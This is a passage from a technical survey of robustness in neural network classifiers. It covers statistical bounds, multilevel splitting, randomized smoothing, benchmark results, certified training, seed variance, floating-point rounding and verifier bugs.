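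These sample sizes support a claim about only one input and one noise distribution, so testing three million noisy copies of one picture gives no information about the next picture. If the tester draws a new picture each time, the bound applies to the average failure probability over pictures. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, lists this average as "total statistical robustness". An average of 10⁻³ could mean that one picture in a thousand fails every time. How well the average predicts failures in use depends on whether the test pictures resemble those the system will receive.

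The 3/n rule is a simple hypothesis test that rejects any failure probability high enough to make a run without failures unlikely. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu, 2025) also uses hypothesis testing in its proposed measure, "tower robustness", which aims to make assessments before deployment rigorous and more efficient.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Ruling out a given failure probability takes fewer samples than measuring it. To estimate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ to within about 10%, a tester needs around 100 failures, which takes around 10¹¹ samples. Multilevel splitting, a method from 1951 work on particle transmission, reaches rare failures in stages. Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks.

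The method needs a number s that measures how close an input is to failing. For a classifier, s can be the highest raw score among the wrong classes minus the raw score of the right one. It is negative while the label is right and reaches zero when the label fails. If L₁ < L₂ < … < 0 are levels that s must pass on the way, then

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × …

and each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest number of samples.

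Webb and colleagues start with 10,000 noisy inputs and sort them by s. They keep the top 10%, and the lowest s among these becomes the first level. They copy the kept inputs until there are 10,000 again, then move each copy through 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes s below the level. This spreads the copies over the region above the level. The steps also follow the noise distribution, so likely disturbances stay more common than unlikely ones. The new inputs set the next level, and the process repeats until the level reaches zero. If five levels each keep 10% of the inputs and 40% of the last batch fail, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10⁻⁶.

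With these settings, each new level takes ten million runs of the network, which is inefficient for common failures. But a failure ten times rarer needs only one more level. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes roughly 80 million runs, over a thousand times fewer than simple sampling needs for 10% accuracy. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that researchers have also used splitting to estimate how often driving policies with many parameters fail.

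Webb and colleagues tested splitting on Ehlers's collision-detection network, which takes six inputs and comes with 500 properties. Exact verifiers had already shown that 172 of the properties have counterexamples and the other 328 hold. Simple sampling with ten billion samples per property missed the counterexamples to eight of the 172. Splitting found counterexamples to all 172, typically in about three seconds per property. Both methods found none for the other 328.

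Ten billion simple random samples without a failure support the claim that the failure probability is below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is probably true of all those eight properties. But all eight have counterexamples, which sampling can miss when failures are this rare.

Splitting has a similar limit. If no failure exists, the levels approach zero indefinitely, so the program stops once its running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and returns zero. Any failure it finds is a counterexample, but a result of zero doesn't prove that no failure exists. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) considered the method for *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* but decided against it because it seemed to lack formal high-probability guarantees. The copies come from common ancestors, so they are not independent, and they may never reach an isolated region of errors if s doesn't rise on the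 way there. The theory behind the estimate also assumes that s varies continuously, which is true of most neural networks but not of tree ensembles, whose scores jump.

A probability can also come from a proof instead of samples. *PROVEN* (2018) starts from the straight-line bounds that CROWN and similar methods compute. The small network with readings 1.0 and 0.5 shows the idea. At ε = 0.45 the linear method could not prove the label stable, because its bound on A's lead,

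s ≥ 0.222x₁ + 1.778x₂ − 0.311

falls to −0.1 at one corner of the noise set. But the bound is negative only in a small triangle at that corner. If the noise is spread evenly over the square, the triangle contains 1/64 of the probability, so the label is stable with probability of at least 98.4%. (It is in fact always stable.) With thousands of inputs nobody can measure the corner directly, and *PROVEN* uses standard inequalities for sums of independent random numbers. The extra computation is small, and the result involves no sampling error, although it still depends on the chosen noise distribution.

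### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues found a way to get a worst-case guarantee from random noise. They use the original classifier f to build a smoothed classifier g, which gives x the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of x, and their guarantee covers only g.

To certify an input, their program first runs f on 100 noisy copies and notes the most common label, say A. It then runs f on 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many get A. It needs fresh copies because the first batch has already influenced the choice of A, so a count from that batch would be biased. From the count it computes a lower bound p on the probability that f gives A, at a confidence of 99.9%. If p is above one half, the program returns A together with the radius

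R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

and otherwise it abstains. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. To get p = 0.99 at that confidence, about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies have to be labelled A.

The formula is the one for the linear classifier, with an error rate of 1 − p. Suppose someone moves x by a disturbance δ. The noisy copies move with it, and the share that f labels A may fall. Among all possible classifiers that give A to a share p of the copies at x, the share falls most for a linear one whose boundary lies at right angles to δ. For that classifier the new share is

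Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other f does at least as well, so A remains the most common label and g does not change its answer. Nothing in this argument depends on how f works, which is why smoothing can certify networks far too large for an exact verifier.

The threshold classifier, with its boundary at 0.5, is linear. At the input 0.3 with σ = 0.1, noise has to exceed two standard deviations to change the label, so p is Φ(2), or 0.977. The radius is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which equals the distance to the boundary. For curved boundaries the true radius may be larger, but Cohen and colleagues proved that knowing p alone is never enough to guarantee a larger one.

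The radius of 0.58 is a Euclidean distance for pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, so the change it allows in each value depends on how many values change. If only one pixel changes, it can move by 148 of 255 grey levels. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each can move by only 0.4 of a level. The certificate therefore doesn't cover a change of one level in every colour value, which is the noise level set for the vision transformers in the 2026 competition. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the same radius covers a change of five levels in every pixel.

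The radius grows slowly with the number of samples. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound on p stays just below 1 and the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, which is 0.95 here. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies. A larger σ also raises the radius, but the noise then hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues therefore train f on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean ones can't be expected to recognise noisy ones.

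The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, so a system that runs the base classifier f alone has no guarantee. f may also give the undisturbed input a different label than g does. A program can't compute g exactly, because g's label depends on probabilities that the program can only estimate. Instead, it takes a vote among a smaller number of noisy copies than certification uses, and abstains if the vote is close. A disturbance inside the certified radius can make the vote close enough that the program abstains. On ImageNet, each prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, and the program abstained 12% of the time. With 10,000 copies, it abstained 1% of the time. Certifying an image took 110 seconds.

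The 99.9% confidence applies to each certificate separately. If an engineer certifies 3,000 inputs, up to three wrong certificates would be unsurprising.

### Which measure suits safety?

Zhao notes that smoothing is a worst-case method even though it uses random noise, because it produces a radius within which no disturbance changes the label. Probabilistic robustness is a weaker requirement, and its advocates think it is usually the right one. Webb and colleagues argue that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of failure is below a threshold. Their example is a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train a network that never fails, or to prove that it never does, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe to sell. A verifier that reports "not robust" because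 of one counterexample is little help with that decision.

Zhao adds that worst-case evaluation is particularly relevant to attacks, and often unnecessary where nobody is trying to cause a failure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *PRBench* that managing residual risks, those left after developers have done what they can, is more realistic in practice than eliminating all errors. Webb and colleagues accept that their measure may be the wrong one against an effective adversary, who needs only a single counterexample, however improbable.

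Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani find probabilistic guarantees plausible for uses that are not safety-critical, such as checking that a model treats individuals fairly. For software in hazardous situations, they want a guarantee that no misclassifications occur, or at least to know when no such guarantee is available. They conclude that random sampling may not be acceptable in a safety case unless someone can show mathematically how the samples relate to the required safety property.

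That condition is reasonable, and sampling can meet it when the property is a failure rate under a stated noise distribution, because the 3/n rule then relates the samples to the property mathematically. If the safety requirement is that the label never changes inside a box, no number of samples from the box will establish it. So the two sides disagree more about what the requirement should be than about statistics.

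Certified accuracy, the stricter measure, also relies on sampling. Each proof removes the uncertainty within one box of noisy inputs, but uncertainty remains about which inputs will occur. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani checked their detectors on 3,000 samples from a simulator. As an estimate for everything the simulator could produce, a certified accuracy of about 50% on those samples has a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points either way.

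A more serious weakness of probabilistic robustness is that the tester has to choose a noise distribution. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Zhao, concede that the right distribution is rarely known in practice and that a badly chosen one can make the risk look smaller than it is. For example, Ford and colleagues found that an image network was 57% accurate on photographs with heavy Gaussian noise, but only 10% accurate on the same noisy photographs after ordinary JPEG compression, although people can hardly see the difference. A test with Gaussian noise alone would have missed most of the problem.

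Wang and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the lowest probability of a correct label across a set of plausible noise distributions. For the threshold classifier with an input of 0.45 and noise spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the label is correct with probability 0.75. If the engineer knows only that the noise is spread evenly over some interval of width 0.1 within those limits, perhaps because the sensor may have drifted, the worst case is an interval from 0 to 0.1, and the probability falls to 0.5. If any distribution within the limits is possible, including one that always adds 0.06, the probability is 0, and the measure is the same as worst-case robustness. Knowing more about the noise lets the engineer rule out some distributions, which can raise the result above the worst case.

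Wang and colleagues searched for the worst noise distribution for a real network by training a small network to produce mixtures of Gaussian distributions that cause as many errors as possible. As intended, their robustness estimates were lower than those from the usual fixed distributions. But the search covers only such mixtures and may miss the worst of them, so the true minimum could be lower still.

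A failure probability also treats every failure as equally bad. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) argues that safety-critical systems need a measure that accounts for rare but severe events. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at 1% is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. If one case in a thousand causes a loss of 100 and the rest cause none, the average loss is 0.1 but the CVaR at 1% is 10. Worst-case CVaR is the highest CVaR over a set of possible distributions. To use either measure on a classifier, someone must first decide how bad each wrong label is, which depends on what the rest of the system does with that label.

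The choice of measure also depends on the number of inputs. With six readings, √d is only about 2.4, so random noise is not much less harmful than the worst case. VoTE can also search the whole noise set, so there is little reason to rely on sampling. For a large image network, a proof may be infeasible, and sensor noise may never produce the worst case, so a failure rate under carefully measured noise is a better guide to ordinary use. But if the requirement is 10⁻⁹ per image, simple sampling would take 25 days per picture for the image network in the table, and the engineer would also need to know the noise distribution accurately, even for its rarest values.

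## How robust are current classifiers, and what does robustness cost?

A network can give the same label under almost all random noise and still fail every worst-case test, so the two kinds of robustness have to be reported separately. Zhang and colleagues measured both for the 229 networks in PRBench, which cover 10 designs and 7 image datasets.

### Random noise and worst-case noise

Standard training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that is high when the correct label gets a low score. Noise training does the same with random noise added to each image. Adversarial training adds the most harmful noise it can find. Before each update, projected gradient descent searches the noise set for the disturbance δ that raises the loss L the most, and the update then lowers the loss on that disturbed image. The aim is to find weights that minimise the average, over all training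 examples, of

max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The table shows PRBench results for the ResNet-18 network design on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The random noise is spread evenly over a box whose radius is given on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst-case column gives the share of images that the network still classified correctly under AutoAttack, a strong set of searches for harmful noise.

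| Training | Accuracy (%) | Right in random noise, radius 0.03 (%) | Right in random noise, radius 0.12 (%) | Right in worst-case noise (%) | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9 | 97.6 | 47.1 | 0.0 | 3 |
| Evenly spread noise | 94.2 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 0.0 | 3 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8 | 99.6 | 94.9 | 46.3 | 30 |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.6 | 99.6 | 94.7 | 44.8 | 27 |

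KL-PGD searches for the noise that moves the classifier's scores furthest from its scores on the clean image. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually improves both kinds of robustness but lowers accuracy on clean images, and that robustness to random noise comes "for free". They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at random noise.

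That suggestion depends on how they count. The random-noise columns cover only images that the network labels correctly without noise, while the worst-case column covers all test images. Multiplying the random-noise figures by accuracy brings the other images back in as failures. At radius 0.03, the standard network is then right 92.6% of the time, the noise-trained one 93.3% and the PGD-trained one 83.5%. At radius 0.12 the order reverses, with 44.6%, 66.4% and 79.5%. But a network trained on Gaussian noise gets 92.8% at the smaller radius and 79.6% at the larger, so it does at least as well as the PGD-trained network at both. (These products ignore images that noise happens to correct.)

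Zhang and colleagues leave out misclassified images because a wrong label is no use even if it is stable. That is a fair reason not to count such images as successes, but one of the papers they quote in support would give a misclassified image a robustness of 0, as the multiplication does, instead of leaving it out. By these figures, training on Gaussian noise is the better choice for a camera that faces ordinary sensor noise.

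The worst-case figures depend on the strength of the search. One network, trained on the most harmful of several random samples, kept 41.8% of labels under a ten-step search, 33.5% under a twenty-step search, and none under a different kind of search. The 46.3% for PGD is likewise an upper limit. The figures also depend on which images the tester uses. The PGD-trained network was 25 percentage points more robust on its own training images than on test images.

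### Blur, weather and other common corruptions

Fog or a badly focused lens can change a picture far more than a box of radius 0.03 allows. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, which applies simulated noise, blur, weather and digital effects to ImageNet photographs at graded strengths. For each effect, they add up a classifier's error rates over all strengths and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. Error rates of 20%, 30% and 40% against AlexNet's 40%, 50% and 60% would give 90/150, or 60%. The average over all effects is the classifier's score, and lower is better. A classifier can improve this score just by making fewer mistakes on clean pictures, even if each effect still adds as many percentage points to its error rate as before.

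In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) ran a similar test on 11 vision-language models, which take a picture and text as input and reply in text. On a multiple-choice question, such a model works as a classifier whose labels are the answer options. The test used 49 effects, most of them at three strengths, which made 133 settings. The main results cover nine models.

The nine models averaged about 88% on clean images from MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the picture. Most mild effects lowered accuracy by a percentage point or less, but each model lost 26 to 34 points under at least one setting. The largest drops came from enlarging the image by resampling and from elastic distortion. How bad a picture looks to a person was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. Strong darkening lowered it by 1.6 points on average, while mild glass blur, which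 shuffles nearby pixels, lowered it by 8.1.

Turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, and inverting its colours lowered them by 10.1. Inverting the colours may also make the original answer wrong, for example when a question asks what colour a car is, so some of the loss may not be a failure of the models.

Saxena and colleagues also tested the models without the pictures. Accuracy on MMBench fell to about 41%, so the models relied heavily on the pictures there. On MMMU-Pro, which is harder, accuracy was only about 36% with the pictures and 24% without them. One model did slightly better on average with damaged pictures than with clean ones. A model that makes little use of pictures will appear robust to almost any change in them.

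Steady accuracy can also hide changed answers, as it did for ResNet50 in the example from Hu and colleagues. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models with 19 types of corruption and found that mild corruption could raise accuracy while making predictions less reliable. They chose questions whose answers respond to corruption, so we can't infer from their results how often this happens on ordinary questions.

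*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes vision-language models as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their huge training sets contain many poor-quality pictures, but less robust to noise, blur and snow. The effects vary between models. In VLM-RobustBench, strong shot noise, the graininess of a picture taken in poor light, lowered the score of Google's Gemma model by 12.9 points but those of the Qwen models by only about 5. Engineers therefore can't use one model's result to predict another's, even when the two have similar accuracy.

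### Training for a proof

Adversarial training makes harmful noise harder to find but does not guarantee robustness. Certified training includes a verifier's bounds in the loss, which makes the trained network easier to prove robust.

The small network with readings 1.0 and 0.5 shows how this works. Without noise, class A leads by s = 1. The usual loss for two classes is

L = ln(1 + e^(−s))

which is 0.31 here. At ε = 0.4 the smallest lead that noise can cause is 0.2, and the loss there is 0.60. Adversarial training uses this value if its search finds the worst case, and a lower one if it doesn't. Certified training uses the lower bound on the lead instead. The interval bound is −0.6, which gives a loss of 1.04. This "verified loss" can never be below the true worst-case loss. Lowering it pushes the bound up, and once the bound is positive, the label is proved stable.

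At the start of training the interval bounds can be so loose that they swamp everything else. Trainers therefore usually begin with the ordinary loss and widen the noise set gradually. One current method, MTL-IBP, combines the two worst-case losses:

α · (verified loss) + (1 − α) · (adversarial loss)

With α = 0.5, the example's loss is 0.82. A larger α puts more weight on the proof. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that training on intervals currently gives the best results, which is rather surprising because intervals are looser than the alternatives.

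Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained with MTL-IBP, which supplied some of the hardest tasks in the 2026 verification competition. α,β-CROWN checked each network on 10,000 test images, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Tiny ImageNet has small photographs in 200 classes.

| Data and noise radius | Network | Accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
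| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

With noise of two grey levels, the standard-width network provably keeps the right label for about two thirds of the images. At eight grey levels, it does so for about a third, and it misclassifies 43% of the images without noise.

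The wide network at 2/255 seems less robust than the standard one, but the undecided images make this uncertain. The true share of robust images is between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide network and between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard one. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time, and these used more than 800 hours of computing without producing an answer. Kaulen and colleagues found that a limit of 100 seconds per image was enough to compare training methods on CIFAR-10. An engineer who needs a result for a particular image may still want the longer limit.

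The PGD-trained network in PRBench, trained at a radius of about 0.03 (close to 8/255), had an accuracy of 83.8%. Making robustness provable therefore seems to lower accuracy by roughly another 27 points, although the networks also differ in design. In return, the 35.49% is proven, whereas a stronger search could still lower the PGD-trained network's 46.3%.

### How much depends on the random seed

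A number called the seed determines the random weights from which a network starts training. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested how much the seed affects certified robustness. They trained ten small networks to classify handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. Within each group, only the seed differed. They stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% accuracy on the digits or 84% on the Mars pictures. They then ran α,β-CROWN for up to five minutes per image to try to prove each network robust on 100 test images.

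| Data | ε | Mean certified (%) | Standard deviation between seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

The digit networks differed little in accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but the verifier could prove up to 83 more images robust for one network than for another.

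The spread looks less extreme when measured in noise radius. Between ε = 0.006 and 0.008, mean certified accuracy falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 increase in radius, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of about 0.001, or 14% of 0.007. That is still far more than the variation in ordinary accuracy, and whether an engineer gets a proof at exactly 0.007 may depend on chance.

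Le and Cao then split the 100 images in half to see whether the networks that did best on one half also did best on the other. The correlations between halves were at least 0.966 for the digits but fell as low as 0.311 for the Mars pictures. Le and Cao take this as a warning that a seed that does well on one set of images may not do well on new data. But the Mars networks may differ too little for 50 images to rank them reliably. Even with all 100 images, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of nearly 5 points at a certified accuracy of 60%.

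Le and Cao also compare their results with 11 papers on improving certified robustness. The largest gains in those papers ranged from 2 to just under 10 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. They call such gains unconvincing because the spread between seeds is larger. That conclusion is too strong, because they trained their own networks in the ordinary way, while much of the research they criticise uses training designed to produce robustness. Kaulen and colleagues trained each of their certified methods with three seeds and found a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points. Three seeds are few, but the difference is large enough to suggest that certified training makes the outcome much more predictable.

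A proof about a finished network still holds, because it applies to that network's actual weights. But an engineer who retrains the network has to verify it again, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that for some kinds of data, a classifier must lose some accuracy to become robust. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains informally that many weak clues can add up to high accuracy, but a robust classifier has to ignore them.

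Suppose each input has 10,000 weak readings. Each has a mean of +0.03 for class A and −0.03 for class B, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single weak reading matches the class only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. The input also has one strong reading, which is +1 or −1 and matches the class 90% of the time.

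Worst-case noise of 0.06 in every reading can move the mean from +0.03 to −0.03, so a classifier that relies on the mean will almost always fail. The same noise cannot change the sign of the strong reading. A robust classifier therefore has to use the strong reading, and its accuracy drops from 99.9% to 90% no matter how much data it has or how well it is trained.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the mean, because the changes cancel. In this example, only worst-case robustness requires giving up accuracy. This fits the PRBench results, where training on Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by 1.5 points and PGD training lowered it by 11.

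Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 with measurements of real images. In standard collections, they found that images with different labels were more than twice the usual noise radius apart. A boundary can therefore label all those images correctly and stay at least ε away from each of them. On this view, current training methods fail to find such a boundary or to make it work on new images.

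The distances alone don't settle the matter. In the example with 10,000 readings, any two inputs will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one reading, far more than twice the noise radius of 0.06. A classifier could fit any finite set of these inputs robustly, but its accuracy on new inputs would still have to fall. A better reason to agree with Yang and colleagues is that people recognise everyday photographs very accurately and hardly notice a change of a few grey levels. The photographs must therefore contain whatever people rely on to recognise them, although nobody can search for the small change most likely to fool a person as they can for a network.

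Newer results suggest that at least part of the accuracy lost in making classifiers robust is due to how they are trained. In PRBench, an adversarial training method called ALP reached 74.0% accuracy, and 48.4% under worst-case noise, while another, TRADES, reached 83.3% and 49.0%. Kaulen and colleagues got similar improvements from certified training methods just by choosing their settings more carefully. On Tiny ImageNet, new settings for one method, SABR, raised accuracy from the published 28.9% to 40.6% and certified accuracy from 20.5% to 28.9%. Like many others in the field, they chose the settings using the test images, which inflates the results, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gain of nearly 12 points in accuracy. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that extra unlabelled training data can also improve the balance between accuracy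 and robustness.

Simply training against stronger noise does little to improve robustness. In CIFAR-10 experiments reported in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), raising the training radius to 10/255 late in training increased a network's worst-case robustness by only 0.2 points and lowered its best accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6%.

At a radius of 8/255, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has barely risen, from 34.97% for a 2021 method to 35.49% for the best of the 2026 competition networks. Ordinary accuracy rose from 48.9% to 57.2% over the same period, so networks now sacrifice less of it to reach about the same certified accuracy. When a new network beats an old one on both measures, the old one cannot have been at the limit set by the data. The near-standstill in certified accuracy is harder to interpret, because all the leading methods at this radius train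 on interval bounds, and the obstacle could be those bounds rather than the data.

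## Does a proof about a model hold for the program that runs?

A robustness proof is usually about a mathematical function on exact real numbers. The program in a car or an aircraft rounds its results, may store its weights less precisely, and receives data that other software has altered. The verifier can also have bugs.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, enough for every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216. Just above that it can store only even numbers, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again. The result of a sum then depends on the order of the additions:

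(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0

(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

The 64-bit format keeps more digits and gives 1 both times.

A neural network adds up thousands of products. The order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the program processes at once, and it can vary between runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that verifiers don't account for this. Careful verifiers round their lower bounds down and their upper bounds up, so the bounds always contain the exact result. Szász and colleagues call this theoretical soundness. Practical soundness requires the bounds to contain every result the deployed program could return.

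If the verifier adds 512 ones, then 2²⁴, and then −2²⁴, nothing needs rounding, and its bounds contain only the exact answer, 512. A deployed program that starts with 2²⁴ and adds −2²⁴ last would lose each 1 to rounding and return 0.

Szász and colleagues built backdoors by adding a unit that computes such a sum to a classifier of handwritten digits. If the result is unexpected, the unit makes the network give wrong labels. The altered networks were 98.11% accurate with the backdoor inactive and 0.11% accurate with it triggered. Two backdoors respond to the number format and three to the order of addition. The team tested those three in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, two kinds of processor, and batches of one or ten images. They also ran eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, a core part of α,β-CROWN, in ten set-ups on the first 100 test images.

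| What triggers the backdoor | Environments that triggered it | Verifier set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | the intended one of two | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

In PyTorch on a graphics processor, the easiest backdoor was active when the network processed images one at a time and inactive when it processed them in batches of ten. An engineer who measures accuracy in batches and then deploys the network on single images would not notice the backdoor.

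Szász and colleagues conclude that none of the verifiers is practically sound, and that verification should target the deployed program. They attribute the four successes against the harder backdoor to luck, since nothing in those methods guarantees them. If the number format, rounding rules and order of addition are all fixed and known, a verifier that copies them can be sound. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover every order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard, and they do not offer a practically sound verifier.

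But a verifier doesn't need the exact extreme, only a safe limit. In a sum of *n* numbers, each number passes through at most *n* − 1 additions, and each addition introduces a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴. The rounding error in any order is therefore at most about

(n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

For the sum with 512 ones, this is about 1,026. A verifier that widened its bounds by that much would include the result 0 and detect the backdoor, but its bounds would be looser at every unit.

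The same formula suggests that rounding matters little in ordinary networks. If 784 products have sizes that add up to 100, the error is at most about 0.005. Rounding can then change the label only when the top two scores are almost tied, and an engineer can guard against that by setting the verifier to prove a lead of, say, 0.01 instead of one above 0. The errors of several layers add up, so the right margin depends on the network. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce weights of 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ in the same unit. The backdoors are a more serious concern for someone who buys a network from a supplier they do not trust.

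For 16-bit numbers, which have 11 significant binary digits, the formula's error limit for the same 784 products is about 38. This is useless as a guarantee, although typical errors are far smaller.

VoTE avoids the problem by copying the arithmetic of the libraries it checks. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani use 32-bit numbers and sum the trees' outputs before dividing by the number of trees, so VoTE makes the same rounding errors as scikit-learn and CatBoost. It would need a small change for a library that uses 64-bit numbers or divides each tree's output before summing. Copying the arithmetic is practical because a forest of 25 trees needs only 24 additions per class. The precaution matters because forests can produce exact ties. If there are two classes and two trees score class A at 0.3 and 0.7, both classes average 0.5, and a rounding error in the last digit can decide the label.

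### Wrong answers from verifiers

Rounding also makes it harder to judge whether a verifier's answer is right. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but that run also introduces rounding errors. Earlier editions of the verification competition therefore accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem, because one tool could prove a property while another got credit for a counterexample slightly outside the noise set.

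In 2026 the input had to satisfy the limits exactly. The organisers ran the network on that input with a fixed version of a reference program and checked the output. If the output missed the condition for a counterexample by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but its answer could not be used to penalise a tool that had proved the property.

In the small network with readings 1.0 and 0.5, for example, class A's lead never falls below 0.00002 at ε = 0.49999. The label is therefore stable, and a tool that proves it stable is correct. A tool that submits the worst input as a counterexample is wrong but also gets full points. The rule makes the verdict reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot settle such cases, because the reference program itself rounds and another program might give a different answer.

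The published count of incorrect results, which includes missing counterexamples as well as false claims, is 0 for Vibecheck and PyRAT, 1 for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate. Agate is an early-stage tool, and its developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Of NeuralSAT's 94, 86 are on the sentence classifiers and 8 are on networks with planted counterexamples. The published counts do not separate the false proofs among these, which may lead an engineer to accept a bad network, from invalid counterexamples, which may lead them to reject a good one.

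A false proof goes undetected unless someone finds a counterexample. In a 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported every vision transformer robust, and no other tool found a counterexample. The result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts this case and describes how to catch such errors by testing verifiers on networks trained to have counterexamples that only the testers know.

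They choose a random input and a disturbance close to the edge of its noise set. They then train the network to mislabel the disturbed input, which is the planted counterexample, by only a small margin, and to label correctly every harmful disturbance that a search has found in the last 300 rounds. Afterwards they attack the network with much stronger searches and discard any planted counterexample that these find. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In the two networks they measured, the counterexamples lay less than 0.001 from correctly labelled inputs, in noise sets with radii of 0.2 and 0.5.

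α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" up to 10 of the 206 cases robust, depending on their settings, and the 2023 version of Marabou did so for 29. The errors in the first two came from a library that both use to compute bounds. It assumed that a layer that averages blocks of pixels always moves by exactly one block at a time, and it gave wrong bounds without a warning when the blocks overlapped or left gaps. Its developers have fixed it. Nobody needed a malicious network to trigger this bug, and the two tools' agreement would have looked like independent confirmation.

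Zhou and colleagues say that established verifiers are sound in most cases. Their results support this, but less strongly than the low number of errors suggests, because the tools often ran out of time, and a tool that runs out of time cannot give a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues also include cases without planted counterexamples, so that developers cannot assume every case has one. In the version in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every case did have a counterexample. In 2026 several tools proved 14 of the 60 cases robust.

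*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriStress-GT, a framework for building networks that are robust by design but hard to verify. One design uses pairs of ReLU units whose totals are, for example, 0.1 + t and 0.1 − t, where t depends on the input. The totals always add up to 0.2, so the larger one is at least 0.1. If the correct class's score is the larger of the two and every other class scores 0, the label can never change. A verifier that bounds each unit separately has to allow for both being 0 at once, so it cannot prove that the label is fixed without further work.

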